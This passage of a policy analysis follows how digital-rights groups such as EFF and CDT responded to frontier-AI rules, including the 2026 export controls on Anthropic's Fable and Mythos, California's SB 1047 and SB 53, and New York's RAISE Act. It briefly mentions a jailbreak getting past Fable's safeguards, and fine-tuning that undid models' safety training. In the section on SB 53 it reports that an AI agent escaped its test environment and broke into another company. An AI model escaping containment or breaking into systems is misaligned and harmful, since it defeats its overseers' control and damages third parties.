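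These results supported CDT's claim that nobody had yet demonstrated an added risk of such weapons. They couldn't rule one out, since a study can be too small to detect a real difference, and they didn't cover later models. CDT accepted that a future open model might add such a risk and wanted the government to develop reliable tests for it. It also argued that the main obstacles to a biological attack were materials and logistics, so officials would do better to screen orders for synthetic DNA than to restrict models.

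CDT was less convincing when it compared safeguards. In one experiment, fewer than 100 harmful examples undid much of the safety training in both Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. CDT concluded that fragile safeguards might not distinguish open models from closed ones. But OpenAI can close the account of a customer who removes the safeguards, while Meta can't do anything about a downloaded copy of Llama. This difference matters more than how easily each model's safeguards break, and CDT acknowledged elsewhere in its comments that it was "clearly relevant" to safety.

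On hacking, CDT cited the same Microsoft findings that it used in its cloud comments a month later, and they are just as dated here. The marginal-risk test, however, is still useful for assessing any new model.

CDT then ranked the government's options by how likely they were to violate the First Amendment. Requiring a license to publish weights raised the most serious problem, because courts would probably treat the requirement as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. To have any chance of being upheld, it would need clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and a quick way to challenge a refusal in court.

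CDT thought disclosure rules were easier to defend if they applied to commercial publishers and covered uncontroversial facts about a model. It was unsure about making developers report to the government before release. Such a report could warn officials of a serious danger, but officials could also use it to pressure the developer not to publish. Duties to assess and manage risks raised similar problems if they interfered with decisions about what a model may express.

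CDT had few constitutional objections to rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring, housing and lending. It also accepted that the government could set conditions for the models it buys, and could prosecute people who use models to commit crimes or companies that market models for illegal purposes.

The comments also criticized compute thresholds. CDT argued that the number of operations used in training does not "clearly correlate to specific risks," so a rule that restricts publication on that basis might be too broad to survive in court. CDT did not necessarily oppose a threshold that only triggers paperwork, and CDT Europe relied on the EU's threshold a year later.

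Open weights would also serve EFF's 2023 aim of spreading knowledge of AI beyond the big companies. But that aim isn't a position on open weights, and it is unclear what EFF thought in 2023 about the risks of publishing them.

### The controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all users and kept its other models available.

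*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the letter came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says this was the first time the United States had put export controls on an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

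If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law can treat that as sending it abroad, which is called a "deemed export." *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that a hosted model's weights don't go anywhere, since the user gets only access to what the model can do. Whether existing law covers that access is open to debate. The rules apply easily to emailing a file to another country, but they don't fit well when a hosted model answers a user's questions.

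Published models have so far not been subject to such controls, partly because nobody can contain them after release. CDT also noted in 2024 that the export regulations exempted unclassified software that anyone could get without restrictions. An open model as good at hacking as Fable could therefore have stayed online while Fable was offline, even though the open model would have been harder to control later.

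Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Reddie traces the report to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique being used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Hoefer mentions a different explanation, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. Since the letter is not public, outsiders can't tell which concern was decisive.

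On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let trusted companies and agencies on a list use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to "the controls in the June 12 letter."

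In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick, whom Rinehart (2026) quotes in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime." The promise to report malicious activity raises a surveillance question, because Anthropic can find such activity only by examining what its customers do. In his summary, Lutnick doesn't specify what customer information the government would get.

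In their June 18 post for EFF, Noble and McSherry wrongly attributed the controls to "a recent executive order." The June 2 executive order created the voluntary review, while the controls came in the Commerce Department's letter, which a US official confirmed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The correction helps EFF's case because the letter stayed private, whereas the White House publishes executive orders.

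### EFF and the encryption cases

In the 1990s, American export rules restricted encryption software. Putting a program on the internet could count as exporting it, since foreigners could download it. EFF challenged the rules in court, arguing that a programmer who publishes code is expressing ideas.

EFF's post applies the same reasoning to AI. If software is expression, export controls that keep people from sharing it restrict expression, and the First Amendment limits such restrictions. EFF admits that AI models "raise new questions" but thinks that restricting them involves the same constitutional concerns. It also argues that activists, inventors and ordinary people need access to good tools to express themselves, and that security teams need the best models to fix software before attackers find the flaws.

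The best-known encryption case is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel therefore treated the export-license requirement as a prior restraint, and rejected it because it lacked the safeguards a prior restraint needs, such as limits on the licensing officials' discretion.

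But the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion the same year. A withdrawn opinion doesn't bind any court, though lawyers can still use its reasoning. CDT quotes the opinion at length in its comments and mentions the withdrawal only in a footnote. EFF's post doesn't name the case, and its statement that courts recognized the government was "overreaching" makes the victory sound more secure than it was.

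*Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) is a safer precedent. The court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it applied a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, because the export rule targeted what encryption software does rather than the ideas in it. Under that test, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural," and that its rule will directly reduce them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit said that even object code, the machine-readable form of a program, can be expressive, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

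Hoefer draws nearly the opposite lesson from this history. He writes that the policy debates after the encryption lawsuits established that the government can control intangible code. He and EFF are each partly right, because courts have protected code as speech while leaving the government some power over what code does.

### Does the comparison fit AI models?

Judges in the encryption cases cared that programmers could read source code. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and a person looking at them would see only billions of numbers. CDT raised this problem with its own argument and answered that weights may be even more expressive than encryption code, because they reflect a vast amount of human writing and pictures, and anyone with the right software can use them to produce more.

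This is a reasonable answer, since a vinyl record also looks like meaningless grooves until someone plays it. But unlike a musician making a record, people at an AI company don't choose most of the sentences their model will produce. CDT's better argument is that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, which doesn't depend on finding a human author for every sentence.

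Fable raises another difficulty for the free-speech argument. The cryptographers wanted to make their work freely available, whereas Anthropic sold access to Fable and kept its weights secret. EFF described its tradition as opposing limits on "the publication of non-classified software," but the June directive didn't stop anyone from publishing software.

EFF could reply that speech doesn't lose its protection when a company delivers it from a server. If the government barred an American newspaper from letting foreigners read its website, keeping the articles on a computer in New York wouldn't excuse the ban. The comparison works well when a user asks Fable to explain an election, but badly when a user has Fable search a bank's network for a way in. The second user wants the model to do something, and a court might treat the restriction as a rule about conduct.

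Officials were worried about Fable's ability to find software flaws, so a court that followed *Junger* would probably use the more lenient test. The June controls might have failed even that test. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the jailbroken Fable had done. If so, keeping foreigners away from Fable would have done little to stop attackers, who could have used GPT-5.5 instead. The controls also took a model away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's account, because of one narrow technique. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government might have shown a judge evidence it had not made public.

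The government could also reject the comparison with other models. Hoefer distinguishes controls based on incremental risk, which depend on what a model adds to abilities already available, from controls based on capability, which apply to any model with a dangerous ability. EFF, Anthropic and CDT argue from incremental risk. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss capability-based controls too easily, because a government that waits for proof may act only after a dangerous ability has spread.

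That is a strong reason to act early on open weights, since a mistake would be permanent, but a weaker reason to turn off Fable. The department could have let people keep using it while officials checked the evidence, then cut off access if the danger was real. Waiting still carried some risk, because an attacker might have done lasting damage in the meantime, but nobody could have downloaded the weights. Both sides therefore have their best case on open weights, where EFF's comparison with published encryption code fits most closely and the government's claim that it can't wait is strongest.

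The encryption cases help EFF most on process. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no published criteria to meet, and the company said the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. EFF called export controls "especially suspect" when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards. The licensing scheme in *Bernstein* failed because of similar defects, which would be defects whether or not weights count as speech. Anthropic agreed with EFF about the process, but it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. EFF had told Congress eight days earlier that limits on release were unnecessary.

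EFF was more flexible in its post, conceding that real cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations." It wanted AI policy to respond to actual risks, reflect how the technology works, and burden people no more than necessary. This standard is close to the test in *Junger* and would allow a narrow rule backed by good evidence.

### The retaliation claim

The post also discusses a separate lawsuit, *Anthropic v. Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon). Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk," which effectively barred agencies and government contractors from doing business with it. A court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction before they took effect.

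In a brief filed on June 18, EFF argued that the Pentagon was illegally punishing Anthropic for its public refusal. The protected expression is what the company said about its own policies, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a model is speech. The government may not punish a company for such statements, even if it is free to buy AI elsewhere. EFF had filed an earlier brief in the case and said other civil-liberties organizations had also urged the court to block the sanctions. EFF's post credits the new brief to EFF "and our allies" without naming them, so it doesn't show whether CDT or any other digital-rights group joined.

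EFF suspected that the export controls were part of the same campaign, but it left open whether they were "simply a misguided security measure." The evidence of retaliation is weaker for the controls, because officials had received a specific report of a jailbreak, whatever its merit, and dropped the controls after 18 days. EFF's strongest evidence was that models with similar abilities faced only the voluntary review. The later limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the administration had become stricter with OpenAI too. But it did not put export controls on OpenAI's earlier models, so EFF's complaint about unequal treatment still has some basis.

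### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

In July 2026 the debate shifted to open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distilling American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights.

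Anthropic didn't sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement, Anthropic denied ever having asked for a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good." Amodei wanted tighter controls on advanced chips, action against distillation, and safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that some people, including Trump adviser David Sacks, saw calls for closer scrutiny of open models as possible regulatory capture. EFF made the same objection to licensing in 2023, arguing that it would protect incumbents.

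Techdirt (2026), a technology commentary site, argued that restrictions would backfire. It said that open models are becoming part of the internet's basic infrastructure and that a ban would ensure that developers build the open ecosystem on foreign tools. The digital-rights organizations' role in the dispute is unclear.

In its 2024 comments, CDT also pointed out that many of the largest open models already came from China, and warned that restricting American ones might help foreign developers dominate the market. By 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open models accounted for about 61 percent of the use of top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. They blame American export controls for much of China's progress, and cite as further evidence that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model the day after Anthropic turned off Fable,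 and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the controls may have helped it market the model without helping to create it.

CDT was writing about limits on publishing American weights, whereas some officials in 2026 reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese ones. A Chinese laboratory would have trouble claiming First Amendment rights for what it publishes in Beijing. An American who wanted to download the model, study it or build on it would be a better plaintiff, and she could rely on the right to receive information. Her case would be closer to the encryption lawsuits than Anthropic's was, because the weights are already public. The government would answer that it was regulating what businesses run on their computers, and an exception for research would make that answer more convincing.

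## Frontier-model bills in California, New York and Congress

Two years before the dispute over Fable and Mythos, California's legislature put a compute threshold, customer checks, a shutdown duty and limits on release into a single bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill was about catastrophes, while other states were writing AI laws about particular harms. Utah required generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they were synthetic, and Colorado required developers of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that no other state effort had caused as much discussion and controversy as SB 1047.

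### How SB 1047 would have worked

Wiener changed the bill several times, so it matters which version a group had read. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the version of June 2024. That version covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and used computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices. On the costs assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the model would have been covered in 2024 but not after prices had fallen by a third.

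Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to name the tests the developer would run and give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or caused $500 million in damage, and similar harm from a model acting on its own. After training, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

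The developer also had to be able to shut the model down. Open-source developers feared they would have to build a kill switch into weights they were about to publish. The June version of the bill limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled, so a company that published its weights had to be able to shut down the model on its own servers but not on other people's computers.

Open developers were still responsible for copies of their models that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $42 million. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly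 200,000 tokens. A third of GPT-4's training would be about 4 trillion tokens, or 20 million times as much text. The committee kept the threshold but gave a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, power to change it starting in 2027.

Companies that ran computing clusters also had to collect information on any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to record who the customer was, how it paid, what it wanted the machines for, and the IP addresses and times of its log-ins. They had to keep these records for seven years, provide them to the Frontier Model Division or the state attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's training run.

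These checks would have applied to few people. The bill defined a cluster as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, or half that many if the chips run faster by using less precise calculations. A cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The Commerce Department's proposal of the same year would have applied much more widely, covering even a foreigner who rented one cheap server.

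For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $140 million in computing costs, those maximums would be at least $14 million and $42 million. A court could also order the developer to shut down or delete the model, but only if harm had occurred or public safety was in imminent danger.

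The bill's most popular part was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. Even the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that opposed the bill, praised the cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), quotes a concern that the state could accept private donations for the cluster, most likely from the large companies that the rest of the bill regulated.

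### EFF's letter

In a March 26, 2024 letter to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) took a "support if amended" position on the bill. Hayley Tsukayama, who signed the letter, praised the bill's aim of promoting competition and said a well-designed public computing cluster could set high standards for privacy and safety. She wanted California to fund the cluster fully so that it would not depend on the companies it was meant to compete with.

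EFF was less friendly to the bill than the label suggests. It wanted the bill amended "to focus on the creation of CalCompute." If Wiener had agreed, the safety protocols, customer checks and penalties would presumably have been removed, leaving only the plan for CalCompute. EFF did say that assessing the risks of their systems is good practice for developers and should be standard, but it did not say whether a law should require it.

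EFF objected to the customer checks and the shutdown duty together. It did not see clear limits on when the Frontier Model Division, the attorney general or the police could demand customers' information or have a model shut down. It feared "troublesome government control" over models that people were using lawfully. EFF raised these objections a month before CDT filed its comments on the federal cloud rule. It did not make CDT's argument about the Stored Communications Act, although that law also restricts what providers may hand to state officials.

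The complaint about unclear limits was fair. The bill required operators to provide "appropriate records of actions taken under this section," which could mean only proof that the operator had carried out its checks, or also the customers' details and log-ins. The Assembly committee later read it the second way. Requiring a subpoena would have solved most of the problem. The privacy risk was still much smaller than under the federal proposal, since nearly every customer that could afford such a training run would be a company, though the records would include its employees' log-ins.

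The bill was clearer about shutdowns than EFF suggested. It let the attorney general ask a court to order one, so the developer could argue against it before a judge. But the March version also required cluster operators to be ready to shut down "in the event of an emergency," and it did not specify who would decide whether there was one.

EFF also objected to the bill's vague terms and harsh penalties. One definition covered a model that engaged in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior," and EFF pointed out that the bill defined neither half of that phrase. By June, Wiener had replaced the phrase with a reference to behavior that increased the risk of a critical harm. Another clause covered any threat "of comparable severity" to the listed ones. EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, and the June version still didn't specify this.

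Among the bill's penalties, EFF worried most about criminal liability for perjury. The March version let a developer avoid many of the duties by certifying before training, under penalty of perjury, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. EFF thought this would punish developers "for failing to predict the future correctly." Perjury normally requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake should not have been enough, and the bill also protected good-faith errors that a developer reported within 30 days. EFF answered that problems may take longer than 30 days to appear. Its stronger objection was that it doubted anyone could make such a prediction about a model that did not yet exist. The committee agreed in June and removed the exemption.

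EFF quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on phishing emails to show why a developer cannot simply make a model safe. A phishing email looks like any other urgent message, and the harm lies in the linked web page, which the model never sees. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. The point is sound, but phishing is a poor example for this bill. The March version counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model, and people have written phishing emails for decades. A request to find flaws in a power company's software would have been a better example, because defenders and attackers would make the same request.

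EFF also said that the bill's focus on long-term catastrophe drew attention away from present harms, and that confusing rules would leave the field to the companies with the most money. The second objection was to the confusion, not the threshold. EFF did not mention the 10^26 figure, so the letter doesn't show whether it would accept a clearer rule with the same threshold.

### Tracing the position to the vote

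The Senate committee's lists for the April 2 hearing do not include EFF, although EFF's letter was a week old by then. The lists have no heading for conditional support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included that heading in its analysis for June 18 and listed only EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local civil-liberties group, under it.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the final text 30 to 9 the next day, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. A limited search did not find the official lists for those votes. EFF may have kept its position, changed it or stopped following the bill. Even the June entry could repeat the March letter, because committees keep listing a group's position until it sends a new one.

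### Did the bill create a license?

The Assembly committee denied this in its June analysis, writing that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI," does not ban models above a certain amount of computing, and does not impose exorbitant costs on startups. It called the risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

For the first few years, the denial would have been correct. A developer would have tested its own model, decided whether the risk was reasonable, and filed its certification up to 30 days after release. No official would have had to approve anything first. The attorney general could have sued if he thought the developer had decided wrongly.

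From 2028, however, a developer would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor before using or releasing the model. The committee added that rule itself. The Frontier Model Division would have decided who could be an auditor, so the state would have chosen who granted permission instead of granting it directly. A developer would still have been better off than under an ordinary license, because it could have picked among auditors and no official could have held up a release for political reasons. But a startup that couldn't find an auditor would have been stuck, much like one waiting for a license.

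The committee recognized part of the danger. It noted that the division would both decide which companies the law covered and influence how strictly the state enforced it, so the committee put a five-member board in charge of the division. The bill reserved one seat each for academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, but none for a civil-liberties or consumer group. Legislative leaders would fill the other two seats.

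### Mozilla's letter and the August amendments

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 8. Only Mozilla is a digital-rights organization; EleutherAI is a non-profit research laboratory and Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models. They applauded CalCompute, as EFF did, but did not join EFF in asking Wiener to build the bill around it. They called themselves strong proponents of effective regulation but wanted major changes to the bill's structure, mainly to protect open-source developers.

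They thought "reasonable assurance" was too open-ended, and compared the duty to making the author of a word processor promise that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. They added that developers could control users that closely only by harming rights such as privacy. They also wanted a broader definition of open source, since many developers publish weights with legal or technical limits. The letter does not mention the customer checks or the shutdown duty, the two parts that had worried EFF on privacy grounds.

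Their fourth complaint was that the Frontier Model Division would have broad latitude to change the threshold after 2026, while advances in computing pushed startups and universities over the existing one. This worry was mostly misplaced for newly trained models. The division could change the number of operations but not the $100 million cost threshold, so cheaper computing would have taken models out of the law's scope. A university that could train a model with 10^26 operations for $5 million would have had no obligations under the law.

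The June version, however, set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so the division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold far enough to cover a small company that adapted someone else's covered model. The committee's observation about 200,000 tokens gave the division a reason to do so. Mozilla and its co-signers had correctly identified this gap in the bill.

A week later the bill passed another committee with amendments that the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) said would make it "more palatable to Silicon Valley." Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care, and set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, presents the changes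 as the result of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The amendments addressed several of the complaints from both letters but kept the customer checks.

Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway on September 29. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" but that he would not accept a solution without an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He also objected that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. This resembles the objection that the bill had the wrong target, but Newsom wanted a law to cover different models, while EFF wanted the bill to concentrate on a public cluster.

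### What SB 53 kept

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor."

| | SB 1047, June 2024 version | SB 53, as passed |
|---|---|---|
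| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations |
| Fuller duties | Every covered developer | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against critical harm | Must describe the developer's own approach |
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release them | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Not required |
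| Shutdown and customer checks | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 to 30 percent of development cost | $1 million per violation |

A developer above the revenue threshold has to publish a safety framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, whether it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The state doesn't set a standard that the framework must meet, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. This gives companies a reason to make few specific commitments, because each one is another way to break the law.

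The revenue threshold greatly weakens the objection that regulation favors incumbents. A startup that spends $140 million on a training run and earns $50 million a year must publish basic facts before releasing its model, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. An employee could write that in an afternoon. The startup must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. But the threshold lets a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell train one of the world's most capable models without ever publishing a safety framework.

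A developer may not punish employees for reporting it to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company if they reasonably believe that it is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the law's disclosure rules. This whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Amendments removed contractors, and an engineer who notices a danger by chance may not qualify.

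SB 53 also narrows what counts as an incident. The theft of a model's weights is reportable only if someone dies or is injured, whereas under SB 1047 it would have been reportable if it increased the risk of a critical harm. An AI agent that escaped its test environment and broke into another company, as happened in the summer of 2026, might likewise not trigger a report if nobody was injured, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

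The public also won't see everything that developers report. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months by default. That partly addresses Toner's concern about models that never reach the market. But the summaries are confidential, the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish. A group that cares about transparency could support the law because it requires some disclosure, or criticize it because of these limits.

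Companies can also object to disclosure requirements on free-speech grounds. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social-media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. SB 53 is probably safer from such a challenge, since it mostly requires companies to describe their own safety procedures. But CDT had uncontroversial facts in mind when it defended disclosure rules in 2024, and whether a model could kill 50 people is not that kind of fact. A developer might try to challenge the law on that ground.

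SB 53 dropped nearly everything that had troubled EFF in March 2024, including the customer checks, the shutdown duty and the criminal penalty. It kept the focus on catastrophe and still took a first step toward CalCompute, requiring a consortium to design the cluster by 2027.

### Which groups took a side

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the bill's official supporters and opponents as of September 9, 2025, days before the final vote. Two supporters fit the definition of a digital-rights organization reasonably well: Oakland Privacy and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on AI and human rights. Most of the others are AI-safety groups, unions, child-safety organizations and small technology companies. All eight opponents are business associations. EFF, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Access Now, EPIC and Mozilla are on neither list.

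"CDT" appears often in these papers, but it refers to the California Department of Technology, not the Center for Democracy and Technology. SB 53 directs the department to recommend changes to the compute threshold, which the legislature can accept or ignore.

An organization's absence from the lists is only weak evidence that it said nothing about the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis, dated two days later, lists Anthropic as a supporter and the Chamber of Progress as an opponent, but neither appears on the Senate's lists. The committee also warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. The Senate analysis itself quotes a coalition letter praising the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope, which Wiener had already taken away.

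The lists show that Oakland Privacy offered SB 1047 only conditional support and then backed SB 53. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's customer checks, which could explain the shift by a privacy group, but the lists do not include reasons. EFF was still not on the list after the checks were dropped.

### New York and the laws of 2026

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 because it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The revised law drops the ban on release, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first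 violation and $3 million for later ones.

A company that already complies with SB 53 can reuse most of that work in New York, though it has 12 fewer days to report an incident. The two laws together therefore add little to the burden on small developers. New York's legislature, unlike California's, does not publish lists of a bill's supporters and opponents, so it is harder to check which groups took a position. It is unclear whether EFF, CDT or Access Now took one on the RAISE Act, or on the frontier-AI laws that Illinois and California added in 2026.

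### The fight over federal preemption

Industry groups had wanted a single national standard from the start. A coalition of trade associations opposing SB 1047 told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024 that inconsistent state laws would "further fracture the U.S. regulatory landscape," and that California should follow the federal lead in President Biden's executive order. Trump revoked that order nine months later, so if California had deferred to it, developers would have had no frontier rule from either government.

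Congress then considered preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision. In a December executive order, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money.

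The best argument for preemption is that a developer offering the same model in every state could face conflicting rules, such as incompatible safety tests in California and New York, and would have to satisfy both or leave one state. That would be harder for a small developer than for Google, so supporters of preemption can make the same argument that EFF has made against licensing, that the burden favors incumbents. But the conflict has been mild so far. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require disclosure, and a company can publish one document that covers both.

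EFF and CDT both opposed the effort to block state laws. EFF was mainly concerned about automated decisions on jobs, housing and health care, where it thought states had moved faster than Congress to protect people from discrimination. CDT made a similar point about the breadth of the ban, and also argued that a president can't cancel state laws by executive order because that power belongs to Congress.

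These objections are strong against a ban without a federal replacement. A ten-year moratorium would have blocked rules on hiring software and fake sexual images as well as the frontier laws, and put nothing in their place. The objections are weaker against a federal law that sets real duties. In that case it matters whether the federal rule is a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which stops them. California itself imposed a ceiling in SB 53, where one of the changes that narrowed the bill stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

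The debate returned to Congress in June 2026 with a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A Senate draft that September would also have overridden state AI laws. It is unclear how EFF or CDT responded to either draft.

### Does defending state power mean defending the law?

A group can believe that California has the right to pass a frontier law and still think the law is bad. It may be defending the state's power in order to protect a different statute, such as one against discrimination by hiring software. In 2024, EFF asked California to replace most of SB 1047 with a public computing cluster. Its opposition in 2025 to federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI was consistent with that request, because the later dispute was about states' power to legislate rather than the contents of a particular bill.

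So a statement against the ten-year ban should not count as support for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Showing support would take something more specific, such as a letter on the bill, an entry on an official list, or a passage that names the law as one worth saving. By that standard, Oakland Privacy supported SB 53, and EFF's and CDT's views of it are unknown.

The distinction would be harder to maintain if Congress overrode only the frontier laws and left states free to regulate hiring, housing and fake images. A group that opposed such a bill could no longer argue that the bill threatened anti-discrimination laws. The group might still argue that states should be free to experiment, but in practice it would be defending SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and legislators could fairly ask what it thought of those laws.

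## Whether the same objections are applied consistently

EFF and CDT account for most of the positions digital-rights groups have taken on frontier-AI rules. In the table, "no statement found" means a limited search found nothing, and "unclear" means the search was not thorough enough to tell.

| Organization | Compute thresholds | Licensing and review before release | Identity checks on cloud customers | Frontier-model laws | Open weights and export controls |
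|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Opposed caps as bad for innovation (July 2023); no statement on thresholds found | Opposed, as favoring Big Tech (July 2023) and as central control (June 2026) | Objected to SB 1047's checks over government access (March 2024) | Would support SB 1047 only if rebuilt around CalCompute (March 2024) | Opposed export controls over speech and unfair process (June 2026) |
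| CDT | Doubted that compute tracks risk (March 2024) | Backed testing but feared mandatory licensing and arbitrary use (June 2026) | Objected to reporting customers without legal process (April 2024) | No statement found | Opposed licensing of published weights as prior restraint (March 2024) |
| CDT Europe | Relied on the EU threshold but wanted rights risks assessed (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Warned that draft EU rules did not fit open-source licenses (December 2024) |
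| Access Now | No statement found | No statement found | Unclear | No statement found | Unclear |
| EPIC | Unclear | No statement found | Unclear | No statement found | Unclear |
| Mozilla | Objected that officials could change SB 1047's threshold (August 2024) | Unclear | Unclear | Wanted SB 1047 changed to protect open source (August 2024) | Urged the government to protect openness (March 2024) |
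| Public Knowledge | Unclear | Asked Trump to publish the review framework (September 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Oakland Privacy | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Backed SB 1047 conditionally (June 2024), then SB 53 (September 2025) | Unclear |

### EFF from 2023 to June 2026

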